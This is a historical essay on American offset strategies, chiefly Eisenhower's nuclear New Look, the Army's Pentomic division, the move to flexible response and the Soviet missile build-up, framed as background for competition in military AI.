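# Earlier military offset strategies and their lessons for competition in military AI

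## What an offset strategy is

An offset strategy is a plan to compensate for a rival's military strength with a different kind of strength, usually technological, instead of matching it. A country outnumbered three to one in tanks, for example, can build more tanks, or it can look for a weapon or a way of fighting that makes the enemy's extra tanks matter less. The term comes from American defence policy, where officials have applied it to three episodes: reliance on nuclear weapons in the 1950s, the turn to precision weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, and an effort, begun in 2014, to gain an edge over China and Russia through artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous machines.

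The contrast between offsetting an adversary's forces and matching them is an old one in the Pentagon. In a January 1981 report to Congress, Harold Brown, then defence secretary, called superior technology a way to balance military power "other than matching an adversary tank-for-tank or soldier-for-soldier". *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a RAND Corporation study sponsored by the Pentagon's Joint History Office, quotes the report.

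Militaries usually choose not to match a rival's forces because doing so would take too much money or too many people. Robert Work, deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017 and the main advocate of the third offset, traces this practice to the Second World War. In the interview *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence* (Manea, 2018), he says American planners estimated that beating the Axis would take more than 200 infantry divisions and about 280 air combat groups. An army of that size would have stripped the arms factories of workers, so the planners limited the infantry to 90 divisions, kept all the air groups, and relied on air power to make up the difference. Air power did so, but only narrowly. During the Battle of the Bulge in 1944, the army ran out of infantry and rushed untrained men to the front. An offset leaves the original weakness in place, so anything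 that reduces the compensating strength exposes it again.

Unlike an offset strategy, ordinary modernization, such as replacing old equipment, need not respond to a rival's particular strength. In the 1990s and early 2000s the Pentagon went beyond routine replacement with very ambitious programmes such as Future Combat Systems, an Army plan for networked vehicles and sensors. Gentile and colleagues distinguish these programmes from the offsets because planners had no specific battlefield problem to solve and wanted forces that could meet a wide range of threats.

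William Perry, one of the architects of the 1970s effort, made a similar distinction. In remarks published in *Perry on Precision Strike* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1997), he explained why the Pentagon had stopped using the word "offset" for a policy that relied on largely the same technology. Against Iraq, Iran or North Korea, the United States faced roughly equal numbers and had no numerical disadvantage to offset, so officials now spoke of "force dominance".

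An offset strategy requires more than a better weapon. At a 2015 conference, Work insisted that new technology has to come with new ways of organizing and fighting a campaign (U.S. Department of Defense, *Reagan Defense Forum* transcript). The Army doctrines of the 1970s and early 1980s support his point to some extent, since they relied on equipment that already existed or had proved itself, and much of the hoped-for gain was to come from how commanders would use it.

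### The three American offsets

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, the Soviet Union had far larger ground forces in Europe than the United States and its NATO allies. Eisenhower estimated that the West would need 92 divisions to have any chance of checking 175 Soviet ones, according to Work's speech *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (Small Wars Journal, 2015). He thought that many divisions unaffordable. The first offset strategy used America's large lead in nuclear weapons to compensate for this disadvantage. Under the policy in the National Security Council paper NSC 162/2 (1953), the United States kept a smaller army and threatened to answer an invasion with nuclear strikes.

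By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear weapons, and a threat to start a nuclear war over an invasion of West Germany had become hard to believe. Perry recalled that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, still had about three times as many tanks, artillery pieces and armoured personnel carriers as its opponents. The second offset, from the mid-1970s through the late 1980s, was meant to counter this advantage with precision strike, which means finding distant targets and hitting them with guided non-nuclear weapons. Its best-known products were stealth aircraft and Assault Breaker, a trial of sensors and missiles that could break up tank formations far behind the front.

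Defence secretary Chuck Hagel announced the third offset in November 2014, and Work ran it. The rivals were now China and Russia, and numbers were not the main problem. In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), Work listed three problems he wanted to offset. Most American forces are based at home and would reach a war late. China and Russia had nearly matched the American ability to link sensors to long-range guided weapons. Both had also spent heavily on cyber, electronic and anti-satellite weapons that could disable American networks. His remedy was to build AI and autonomy into those networks.

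The third case fits the definition least well. At a Brookings (2016) event, Work described the aim as keeping "conventional overmatch", which sounds more like preserving a lead than making up for a shortfall, and closer to what Perry called dominance. But unlike the programmes of the 1990s, Work's strategy had specific opponents and a definite operational problem.

### Terms for judging an offset

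Work described offset strategies as "all deterrence". Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act, by making the action look too harmful to the opponent or too likely to fail. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2025) contrasts it with compellence, the use of threats to force someone to act. Eisenhower's threat to answer an invasion of Western Europe with nuclear weapons was deterrence, because Moscow could comply by not invading.

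Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A country with a missile submarine hidden at sea can retaliate even if an attacker has destroyed all its bomber bases. Work thought this capability so basic that he adopted the political scientist John Mearsheimer's definition of a great power as a state that can take on the United States in a conventional war and has a nuclear force able to survive a first strike.

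Counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's weapons and command systems rather than its cities, threaten its ability to launch a second strike. The same missile is a counterforce weapon when aimed at an enemy missile silo but not when aimed at a capital, which is one reason outsiders find it hard to infer a rival's intentions from its arsenal.

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Two states that each keep all their bombers on a few open airfields lack it, because whichever attacks first may destroy the other's bombers on the ground. Arms-race stability is a condition in which neither side has a strong reason to add or change weapons because of what the other has. It breaks down when, for example, one state builds missile defences and its rival builds extra warheads to get through them. Two states can have one kind of stability without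 the other. For example, both might keep adding submarines in an expensive arms race while neither is tempted to strike first.

Cost imposition, finally, is making a rival spend more on its response than one's own move cost. Andrew Marshall, who later headed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, hoped in 1972 that American modernization would "induce Soviet costs to rise" as Moscow tried to keep up. To meet the definition, the Soviet response also had to cost more than the American modernization. The side making the move can instead end up spending more than its rival. Work told Manea that interceptors cost much more than the guided missiles they stop, so an attacker who fires large salvos imposes costs on the defender.

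These aims can conflict. A weapon that makes an invasion look hopeless may strengthen deterrence but weaken crisis stability if it also gives the other side a reason to shoot early.

### Is the offset story sound history?

The numbering of offset strategies as first, second and third dates from 2014. Gentile and colleagues call the labels "ahistorical". Nobody in the Eisenhower administration spoke of a First Offset, and in the 1970s only a few people, including Brown, described what they were doing as an offset. Work credits the idea of a lineage to Paul Kaminski, who had led much of the work on stealth. In a video from January 2014, Kaminski said the United States had used an "offset strategy" twice, but he did not number them. After watching the video and talking to Kaminski, Work had the "hook" he wanted for his own plans.

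Many in the Pentagon disliked Work's ideas in 2014, and the White House did not want officials to describe China as a potential adversary. A story in which American technology had twice overcome a stronger opponent made it easier to argue for a third attempt, though Work came to think that a plainer name might have stirred up less opposition. Stephanie O'Sullivan, then a senior US intelligence official, told the RAND team that Work wanted to inspire people and that the "myth" of the earlier offsets helped. Gentile and colleagues liken this to the stories that regiments tell about their past to build cohesion. They consider the accuracy of the narrative "beside the point" for that purpose, but it matters to anyone who wants to learn from the earlier cases.

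More of the story is true than the word "myth" suggests, at least about intentions. Eisenhower did choose nuclear weapons over a larger army. In *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, the defence scholar Tomes (2014) describes a deliberate, funded programme and dates it to 1973, when Malcolm Currie took over Pentagon research. Currie planned to put about 40 per cent of the 1977 research budget, more than four billion dollars, into battlefield problems. Tomes also cites Perry's claim that five administrations pursued the strategy consistently. That claim deserves some caution because Perry was describing his own work after the 1991 Gulf War had made it famous.

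The title of the Pentagon's history of Brown's tenure, *Offsetting the Soviet Military Challenge*, is weaker evidence than it seems. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the book came out in June 2017, well into Work's campaign, and that the department's chief historian called it an authorized history but not an official one.

A more serious problem is that nobody can show that either offset would have stopped a Warsaw Pact attack, because the Pact never attacked. Gentile and colleagues conclude that the third offset rested on an understanding of history "that cannot be proven". Perry himself said, "Thankfully, we never had our offset strategy tested." American forces did use the offset weapons against Iraq in 1991, but Iraq's army was much weaker than the Warsaw Pact forces the weapons were designed to fight. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that the whole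 approach depends on "untested assumptions" about how much technology improves a military's effectiveness.

Work and Perry answer that the offsets were meant instead to prevent the war, and that they succeeded. Moon (2015), in *Work Calls for Third Offset Strategy to Bolster Future of Warfighting*, reports Work's view that the first two offsets had served the Pentagon well for 25 years. Work told Manea that the first one "worked". His evidence was that Soviet planners redesigned their campaign around successive waves of conventional attacks, to break through and get behind NATO's lines before its leaders could agree to use nuclear weapons.

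This shows that Soviet planners took the weapons seriously, but not that the weapons held them back. A general staff that works out how to win before the other side can use nuclear weapons may not have given up on attacking, and Work admits that we will never know whether NATO would have approved the strikes. His evidence better supports the claim that offsets change what rivals prepare for than the claim that they keep the peace.

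Perry's version is more careful. In a 1997 remark that Manea quotes, he described containment, deterrence and the offset strategy as parts of a "holding strategy". He argued that it prevented another world war and checked Soviet expansion until the Soviet system collapsed under its own contradictions, though it did not remove the causes of the Cold War. If that is right, an offset only has to gain time, not win a war or last for ever, and the lack of a battlefield test is a sign of success. But the peace has other possible explanations. Soviet leaders may never have meant to invade, or the fear of nuclear war may have restrained them throughout, with precision weapons adding little.

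A holding strategy also makes sense only if time favours the side using it, as it turned out to favour the United States against the Soviet Union. When Manea asked whether the third offset was a holding strategy too, Work said it might be one toward Russia, whose economy and population looked weak over the long run. He preferred to call it a "hedging strategy" toward China, whose economy could overtake the American one.

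Strategic success may not be enough. *Superiority at any Price* (2014), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank Work once led, argues that the first offset met the demands of competition with Moscow but "failed in crucial respects" in its political context.

Historians cannot test how the Cold War would have gone without the offsets, but they can use the record to settle narrower questions about each case: what the advantage was, how long it lasted, how rivals responded, whether the new weapons made either side readier to strike first in a crisis, and what happened to arms control. Robert Work credited precision weapons with a lead of 30 to 40 years and did not expect AI to provide a lead nearly that long. He assumed that rivals always respond, and he attributed the first offset's decline to the Soviet response. Offsets and arms control can affect each other. Gentile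 and colleagues point out that treaties limiting nuclear arsenals made conventional deterrence more important and so helped bring about the second offset.

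## The nuclear offset and why its value declined

Dwight Eisenhower's decision to offset the Soviet advantage in numbers with nuclear weapons came as much from concern about spending as from any theory of nuclear war. When he became president in January 1953, the United States was fighting in Korea and had about 3.5 million people in its armed forces. The federal budget was heading for a deficit of $9.4 billion, and tax rates were close to their Second World War peak. NSC 141, a paper left by the outgoing Truman administration, called for roughly $20 billion more in security spending.

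### The decision of 1953

The National Security Council (NSC), where the president meets his senior advisers, debated a draft of the new policy on 7 October 1953. The State Department later published the minutes in its series Foreign Relations of the United States as *Memorandum of Discussion at the 165th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953). One camp held that the country had to pay whatever its security required. The other, made up of the Treasury and the Bureau of the Budget, thought that decades of heavy military spending could also threaten the country by weakening the economy and changing how Americans lived. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, would accept a change in how Americans lived if defeating the Soviet threat required it.

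Eisenhower leaned towards the Treasury's view. He said Americans would put up with anything for a year or two, but an open-ended effort on that scale would need compulsory controls. The country could "lick the whole world", he said, if it was willing to adopt Hitler's system. George Humphrey, the treasury secretary, thought the government could "mulct the country for five years but not for twenty".

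Nobody in the discussions had figures showing how much defence spending would harm the economy. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, complained that the Council had never seen an estimate of what the common defence would cost. Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, pointed out that American living standards had never been higher and thought the country could spend more without changing its way of life. According to the final policy paper, no one could determine in advance the level of spending at which serious damage would begin. The fear of economic harm was therefore a guess about what a democracy would tolerate over decades, though a reasonable one, given that the Soviet Union was devoting about a sixth of its national output to its military and showed no sign of stopping.

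Eisenhower approved the paper, NSC 162/2, on 30 October. It called for the ability to inflict "massive retaliatory damage", American and allied forces ready to meet an attack and hold vital areas, and an industrial base that could support a general war (National Security Council, 1953). It emphasised the first. NATO's armies could not stop a full-scale Soviet attack from overrunning Western Europe, even with the planned German divisions, so the "major deterrent" there was America's clear determination to use its atomic weapons. Officials called the programme the New Look, and its central threat became known as massive retaliation after Dulles described it in a speech in January 1954.

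The *Memorandum of Discussion at the 168th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records an argument over the word "emphasis" the day before. Admiral Robert Carney, the chief of naval operations, said it was too early to reshape US forces because the country had not given up any of its commitments, and he warned against depending entirely on one kind of force. Eisenhower replied that deterring a war was more important than winning one and that the power to retaliate was the best deterrent. He refused to let the record of action note a dissent by the Chiefs.

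Carney had a point, though. The Chiefs had concluded that only bringing troops home from overseas would save substantial money. Dulles feared that a clumsy withdrawal would break up the alliance, and the Council accepted that any major withdrawal under the conditions at the time would badly damage it. Although nuclear weapons were supposed to make up for missing divisions, the existing divisions had to stay in Europe for political reasons.

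The best-known sentence in NSC 162/2, in paragraph 39b, says that in the event of hostilities the United States would "consider nuclear weapons to be as available for use as other munitions". This reads like a decision to use them in any war, which goes further than Eisenhower had at the 7 October meeting, when he told the Chiefs to count on nuclear weapons in a general war but not to plan on them in "minor affairs". By the end of the year the State and Defense Departments disagreed about what the sentence meant. Walter Bedell Smith, Dulles's deputy, explained the State Department's reading in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President* (Smith, 1953). He argued that the paragraph mainly allowed the military to plan on having the weapons, and that the president would still decide each case after asking whether nuclear use would widen the war or lose the support of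 allies.

Even on Smith's reading, the sentence had large consequences. A military that plans on having nuclear weapons will buy less of what it would need to fight without them, so after some years a president may be unable to fight a conventional war even if he wants to.

### Fewer soldiers and more warheads

The Army bore most of the burden of the change. The figures below come from Fairchild's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*, the Joint Chiefs' official history of 1957 to 1960, and the totals and percentages are calculated from them.

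| Service | Start of 1953 | Start of 1957 | June 1960 | Change, 1953–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,500,000 | 1,000,000 | 873,000 | −42% |
| Navy | 800,000 | 670,000 | 618,000 | −23% |
| Marine Corps | 230,000 | 200,000 | 171,000 | −26% |
| Air Force | 950,000 | 910,000 | 815,000 | −14% |
| Total | 3,480,000 | 2,780,000 | 2,477,000 | −29% |

Army divisions fell from 18 in 1956 to 14 in 1960. Wilson described the approach as maximizing air power and minimizing the foot soldier. The Air Force received nearly half of a typical defence budget in these years, the Navy and Marines a little over a quarter, and the Army less than a quarter.

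Total spending fell less than these cuts suggest. Federal outlays on national defence were about $53 billion in fiscal 1953, dropped to about $43 billion by 1956, and were back at about $50 billion in 1961. Because the economy grew, spending fell from about 14 per cent of national output to about 9. In July 1957 Eisenhower told the Council that, barring an emergency, he would hold the Pentagon's own budget to $38 billion a year for the rest of his term. He nearly succeeded, as Congress voted the services $39.8 billion for fiscal 1959 and $40.5 billion for fiscal 1961. Some of the early drop would have happened under any president, since the Korean War ended in July 1953.

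The nuclear stockpile grew much faster than any other part of the military shrank. According to declassified totals, the United States had about 1,170 warheads in 1953, 3,700 in 1956 and 22,200 in 1961.

### The decline that the Council expected

The National Security Council knew in 1953 that this advantage would not last. Paragraph 6 of NSC 162/2 describes a future in which both countries have "atomic plenty" and ample means of delivery, so that each could do critical damage to the other and neither could prevent retaliation. The Council thought this might produce a stalemate in which both sides were reluctant to start a general war, unless Soviet leaders came to believe that a surprise attack could destroy the American ability to retaliate.

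The Council worried more about smaller conflicts. It wrote that as general war grows more devastating for both sides, the threat of it "becomes less available as a sanction against local aggression".

Suppose the United States threatens nuclear war over an attack on a minor ally. While the Soviet Union cannot hit back, carrying out that threat would do Americans fairly little harm, so Moscow has reason to believe it. Once the Soviet Union can destroy American cities, the threat is believable only if what is at stake is worth losing them. A threat to retaliate for an attack on the United States itself loses almost no credibility, but a threat over West Berlin loses a good deal, and one over a small island off the Chinese coast loses more. An opponent who understands this will look for gains too small to justify that loss of cities.

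The process had already begun when Eisenhower signed the paper. The Council estimated that Soviet bombers on one-way missions could do serious damage to the United States in 1953. Paragraph 45 therefore set the aim of reaching a strong position to resist and negotiate before both sides had plenty of atomic weapons. This resembles what William Perry later called a holding strategy, except that the Council could foresee roughly when it would stop working.

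An earlier draft would have required a radical review of the whole policy towards the Soviet Union once there was substantial evidence that Moscow was likely to gain the ability to knock out America's atomic forces. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that the government would ever be sure of such evidence or have time to act on it. The Council replaced the requirement with periodic reports.

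The Council's *Guidelines Under NSC 162/2 for FY 1956* (1954) noted that intelligence agencies had already raised their estimates of Soviet nuclear weapons and delivery systems, as expected. In December 1954 the Planning Board, the staff group that drafted papers for the Council, proposed a successor policy, NSC 5440. This *Draft Statement of Policy Prepared by the National Security Council Planning Board* (1954) estimated that the Soviet Union would be able to strike a "crippling blow" in about five years. The Board expected "mutual deterrence" to follow, and Communist attempts at local expansion to increase under it. It concluded that the United States must never have to choose between ignoring a local attack and responding in a way that its own people or its allies thought would risk nuclear devastation. However, the same paragraph kept nuclear weapons available for local wars.

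This tension remained in the two successors that Eisenhower approved, NSC 5501 in January 1955 and NSC 5602/1 in March 1956. Under the 1956 policy, the United States would use nuclear weapons in general war and also "in military operations short of general war as authorized by the President" (reproduced in Wellerstein, 2020, *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*). Fairchild reports that in the same policy the Council cautioned against relying so heavily on tactical weapons that a decision to intervene would probably mean a decision to use nuclear weapons.

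### The allies' problem

The threat depended on other countries because American bombers needed overseas bases and usually needed the host's consent to use them. In 1953 General Matthew Ridgway told the Council that Winston Churchill and Konrad Adenauer had privately agreed to let the United States launch nuclear attacks from their territory if war broke out, but France's position was unclear. Eisenhower wanted time to win over the allies and warned that nothing would upset the world as much as an announcement that the United States had decided to use these weapons. The Council kept paragraph 39b secret.

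Europeans had good reason to worry, because the war the policy threatened would take place on their soil. In June 1955 a NATO air exercise called Carte Blanche simulated more than 300 nuclear explosions, most of them over West Germany. German newspapers published an estimate of 1.7 million German dead. Europeans also might not have a say in the decision to use nuclear weapons. A White House (1954) memorandum records Eisenhower's view that if American forces stayed in Europe, the United States "must and will retain the freedom" to start using nuclear weapons in response to a threat to those forces.

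As Soviet forces grew, the allies also began to worry that Washington might not use its nuclear weapons at all. In *Draft Briefing Note for 364th NSC Meeting by Cutler*, written for a meeting on 1 May 1958, Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security assistant, reported growing doubt that the United States would use its full nuclear power in response to anything except a direct attack on itself or its forces. He thought this doubt was pushing countries towards neutralism.

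Both fears, though seemingly contradictory, come from depending on another country's nuclear threat. The ally loses if the threat fails to deter and is carried out, and also loses if the enemy stops believing it. More American warheads could not solve either problem.

### The Pentomic division

Making nuclear weapons usable on the battlefield could give a president an option between surrender and all-out war. The Army began reorganizing its divisions for this purpose in 1956. The new "Pentomic" division had five small battle groups instead of regiments. Fairchild also lists five artillery battalions and a battery of nuclear-capable Honest John rockets. The battle groups would spread out so that one Soviet bomb could not destroy the division, then come together to attack through gaps made by American bombs.

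The Pentomic division worked badly. It removed a layer of headquarters, so a division commander had to control five battle groups directly over a much larger area, and each battle-group commander had to do the same with his companies. The Army had too few armoured carriers and long-range radios to move and direct such scattered units. A battle group was also too weak to hold out for long in an ordinary fight, the kind the Army thought most likely. In 1961 the Army decided to replace it with a division built from brigades and interchangeable battalions.

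Better radios and vehicles would have fixed some of these problems, but they would not have shown whether soldiers could keep fighting on a nuclear battlefield or whether the two sides would stop at small nuclear weapons.

### The argument inside the government

Official policy moved further towards nuclear weapons before it moved back. In May 1957 the Council agreed to treat them as conventional weapons from a military point of view, and the resulting paper, NSC 5707/8, dropped the caution of 1956. Fairchild calls this paper the "apogee" of the New Look. Dulles had opposed the change for small wars, arguing that the American public would not accept nuclear use and the allies would not support it.

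Critics attacked it almost at once. That autumn Henry Kissinger's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, a book about the need to prepare for limited war, spent thirteen weeks on the best-seller list. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, and Americans began to fear a "missile gap". In a brief to the president in May 1958, Cutler said that massive retaliation still deterred general war but questioned whether it was a "sure deterrent to limited military aggression". He suggested that in some cases the United States should use only enough force to contain an attack and restore the previous situation.

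The service chiefs were divided. General Maxwell Taylor of the Army, Admiral Arleigh Burke of the Navy and General Randolph Pate of the Marine Corps argued that near-parity would deter both superpowers from massive retaliation except when national survival was at stake. They concluded that the country needed mobile forces that could fight with or without nuclear weapons. Taylor said this would require a shift of emphasis but no vast expansion.

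General Thomas White of the Air Force and General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, disagreed with Taylor. White thought Taylor's approach would lead back to trying to match the Communist bloc without nuclear weapons, which governments had repeatedly judged unaffordable. Twining wanted the term "mutual deterrence" dropped because he thought admitting to it would discourage the allies and invite Moscow to start small wars. He believed the United States already had a tremendous capacity to fight such wars but had chosen, for political reasons, not to use all of it in Korea and Indochina.

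Twining's point about Korea and Indochina was valid, but it supports the opposing argument. If presidents keep deciding against using nuclear weapons in small wars, for reasons that seem sound to them, an enemy can expect the next president to do the same.

Eisenhower was not persuaded by the critics, and the Council left the policy as it was. *Letter from Cutler to McElroy* summarizes the president's comments for Neil McElroy, Wilson's successor as defence secretary. Eisenhower doubted that a "small war" in Europe could stay small. In his view, stronger limited-war forces would either take resources from the nuclear deterrent or require a massive increase in resources, and he wanted to know how the country could support that increase without becoming a "garrison state". *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1956) records him using the same phrase two years earlier, when the Chiefs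 gave him a gloomy assessment of the Soviet threat.

The dispute was about more than budgets. The Army had the most to gain from a new strategy and the Air Force had the most to lose, and in 1959 Eisenhower complained, in a *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, that the Army and Navy wanted to divert money from "our 'big deterrent'". But neither Cutler nor the State Department, which came round to Taylor's position in 1959, had a service budget to protect. State Department officials reported that allied doubts about American willingness to use nuclear weapons in less than vital cases were growing in proportion to Soviet nuclear capability, which was close to what the Council had predicted in 1953.

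In August 1959 Eisenhower approved a new policy text, NSC 5906/1. Under it, the United States still relied mainly on nuclear weapons, but planners had to consider situations short of general war in which using them would "manifestly not be militarily necessary nor appropriate". The Defense Department insisted that this only clarified existing policy. As late as January 1961 the National Security Council saw no need for a "radical" shift of resources to non-nuclear forces.

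### Flexible response

Taylor retired in mid-1959 and published *The Uncertain Trumpet*, in which he called massive retaliation outdated. He proposed "flexible response", a strategy of keeping enough forces of different kinds to answer an attack at whatever level it came, with much more emphasis on conventional ones. Another *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that Eisenhower told the remaining chiefs the book had "deeply disappointed" him. John F. Kennedy, who became president in January 1961, liked the argument. He expanded the armed forces considerably and brought Taylor back as chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 1962. NATO did not adopt flexible response until December 1967, partly because many Europeans feared that better conventional defences would make nuclear retaliation less certain and a war in Europe more likely.

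Under flexible response, NATO would still use nuclear weapons if conventional defence failed, and the American stockpile kept growing until 1967. But the new strategy abandoned the central trade-off of 1953, in which the United States relied on nuclear weapons instead of a larger army.

### Did the policy work?

Eisenhower's defenders argue that his policy saved money and that nobody attacked NATO under it. There is some solid evidence for the first claim. In the spring of 1957 the services listed the minimum forces they considered necessary for essential tasks, which would have cost $52–55 billion a year. Eisenhower held them to about $15 billion less. Walter Poole, who revised Fairchild's history for publication, writes in its preface that the administration's security record looks better after forty years than many thought at the time, in part because it met the "missile gap" without massive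 spending.

But the saving was smaller than the services' lists suggest. In 1959 Twining asked each service to propose forces for itself and for the others. Each proposed as much as it could for itself and the minimum for its rivals, and their requests for themselves came to about 34 per cent more than the ceiling. The true saving was probably several billion dollars a year, still a large sum in the 1950s. Kennedy then spent some of it on the conventional forces that Eisenhower had declined to buy.

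The second claim is much weaker, since Soviet leaders may never have meant to invade. To show that deterrence worked, a historian would need evidence that Soviet leaders wanted to attack and changed their minds because of the American threat. In 1953 the National Security Council gave four reasons why the Soviet Union was unlikely to start a war deliberately: doubtful prospects of victory, the change of leadership after Stalin's death, unrest in Eastern Europe, and American retaliation. Only the last clearly depended on nuclear weapons.

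This makes it hard to know how much of the nuclear build-up was necessary, though it does not prove that the threat was useless. Soviet leaders would have been reckless to ignore the threat, and even a small reduction in the chance of a European war would have been worth a great deal. But at the May 1958 meeting, Eisenhower asked for better information on exactly how large a deterrent the country needed. Several months later, Taylor and Burke told Congress that the United States already had more weapons of mass destruction than it required, even with ample margins. The stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961.

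## The Soviet response to the nuclear offset

On 8 December 1959, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent a secret note to the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee. He proposed cutting the Soviet armed forces by 1 to 1.5 million men, whatever other countries did (*Copy of a Note from N. S. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC*, 1959). He argued that missiles and hydrogen bombs could already destroy any European country that attacked, and that keeping a huge army as well was "irrational" and held back the economy.

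Eisenhower had reasoned similarly in 1953. Khrushchev even saw an advantage if the West did not follow his example, because large armies would continue to strain Western budgets and slow Western growth.

But unlike Eisenhower, Khrushchev had plenty of divisions, and cutting them would reduce the advantage that the American offset was meant to counter. His reasons for the cut were diplomatic. He believed that the largest army in the world frightened people in the West who might otherwise support disarmament, and he wanted to announce the cut before a ten-nation disarmament committee met. He also planned a reserve of territorial divisions, made up of part-time soldiers with civilian jobs, that could be flown to Germany within days.

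### A small missile force and a smaller army

Khrushchev did not think he had to match the American arsenal. *MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018), a study based on Soviet archives, reports that the Soviet General Staff had estimated that destroying the United States completely would take 300 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Khrushchev had about a dozen in early 1960. But he had come home from a visit to America in September 1959 convinced that Eisenhower would consider even one nuclear explosion in an American city too many, in which case a handful of missiles was enough to deter him.

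This was a gamble, since a handful of missiles might not survive a first strike. Khrushchev claimed publicly that the Soviet Union was large enough to scatter and hide its launch sites and keep duplicates in reserve. He was describing a second-strike capability, but according to Craig and Radchenko, the Soviet Union did not have a comprehensive one until the late 1960s.

The Presidium discussed the note on 14 December, and nobody opposed it. Three days later the government set up the Strategic Rocket Forces as a separate branch of the military. On 14 January 1960 Khrushchev told the Supreme Soviet, the national legislature, that he would cut the armed forces by 1.2 million, to 2,423,000.

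The Soviet Union began cutting its military manpower well before it had any ICBMs. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the CIA's work on the subject, manpower peaked at nearly six million in 1952–53 and fell to around four million by the late 1950s. Missiles gave Khrushchev a justification for further cuts, but they cannot explain the earlier ones.

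### The marshals and the Berlin crisis

Senior officers, many of whom owed their posts to Khrushchev, supported him in December but were more guarded in print. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *The Impact of Khrushchev's Troop-Cut Speech on Soviet Military Doctrine* (1960), an American government study of the Soviet press, found that officers now accepted rocket troops as the main service and firepower as a better measure of strength than the size of the army. But Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, told the Supreme Soviet that one type of force could not do everything in a war. The heads of the navy and the air force defended their own services. Another general wrote that nuclear strikes could not defeat a large coalition quickly, which implied a long war and a need for large armies.

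The American analysts thought these might be differences of focus more than real disagreements. In *Warsaw Pact Military Strategy*, a CIA study that drew on secret issues of the Soviet journal *Military Thought*, Parkinson (1965) found a sharper dispute. General Kurochkin, for example, argued in the journal in 1960 that unrestrained nuclear strikes could cause catastrophic losses on both sides, and that ground forces would have the main role in some campaigns. Maxwell Taylor was making a similar case in the United States, and the Soviet generals shared his interest in protecting the ground forces.

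The marshals got their chance to oppose the cuts in 1961, when Khrushchev tried to force the Western powers out of West Berlin. According to Parkinson, they told him that Soviet conventional forces were not ready for a confrontation and that he should suspend the cuts. A source reported that Marshal Andrei Grechko, who commanded the Warsaw Pact's forces, threatened to retire and called it ridiculous to depend on nuclear missiles alone.

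On 8 July 1961 Khrushchev announced that he was suspending the troop cut and raising defence spending. He called both measures temporary and promised to reverse them once the United States showed it was willing to relax tensions. Kennedy had already asked Congress for more defence money that spring. On 25 July he asked for a larger increase and for authority to call up reservists.

Khrushchev presented the halt in army cuts as a response to the American increases. Parkinson suspected that the marshals had used the crisis to overturn a policy they already disliked, though he warned that his conclusions were controversial, and he inferred much from what officers did and did not publish. Both explanations are probably right. The American increases strengthened the marshals' case, but without the marshals Khrushchev could have relied on his missiles and kept cutting the army.

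Khrushchev tried again in December 1963 and February 1964, this time also pointing to the strength of his East European allies. The leading marshals again withheld their support. His colleagues removed him from power in October 1964.

### The build-up to parity

The missile force grew slowly at first. Garthoff gives four operational ICBMs in 1961 and 209 launchers from 1963 to 1965. Craig and Radchenko give a higher early figure, a dozen ICBMs in early 1960. The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, was too bulky to deploy in numbers, and Soviet leaders decided to wait for a better one. American analysts attributed a pause in deployment in 1962 mainly to technical problems.

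From 1965 to 1971 the Soviet Union added about 200 launchers a year, bringing its total to 1,450. By an American estimate, it had 1,527 in October 1972, including 120 that may have had European targets. The United States had stopped at 1,054 in 1967, so the Soviet force passed the American one around 1970. Both sides now had the "atomic plenty" that the National Security Council had forecast in NSC 162/2.

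American intelligence did not foresee the Soviet missile buildup. In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), analysts found no evidence that Moscow was trying to match the United States in intercontinental weapons. They expected it to "attempt to offset US superiority by other means", perhaps by combining missile defences with a smaller but very effective striking force. Instead, the new leadership under Leonid Brezhnev matched the American missiles and also kept the mass army that Khrushchev had wanted to shrink. NATO was still outnumbered and now had a much weaker means of making up for it.

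### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the 1950s American analysts had made the opposite mistake. From 1955 to 1957 they predicted a huge Soviet fleet of heavy bombers, and the press and Congress became alarmed about a "bomber gap". The "missile gap" scare followed the Soviet ICBM test and the launch of Sputnik in 1957. The figures below come from Garthoff. The missile forecasts are the high ends of the analysts' ranges.

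| Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | 700–800 heavy bombers | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| December 1957 | Up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Up to 700 ICBMs by mid-1963 | 209 at most |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 ICBMs by mid-1964 | 209 |
| June 1961 (Air Force only) | Up to 1,450 ICBMs by mid-1966 | 1,450 in 1971 |

Analysts had little information about Soviet factories, so they relied on assumptions, including that the Soviet Union would want what the United States wanted. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) describes how they expected a country with little experience of long-range bombing to copy the American bomber fleet. Soviet planners instead concentrated on nearby enemies. The analysts greatly overestimated the number of heavy bombers and underestimated the number of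 medium bombers, which could reach Europe. An estimate from the early 1960s, published by the State Department, found that Soviet capabilities against Europe and Asia far exceeded those against North America.

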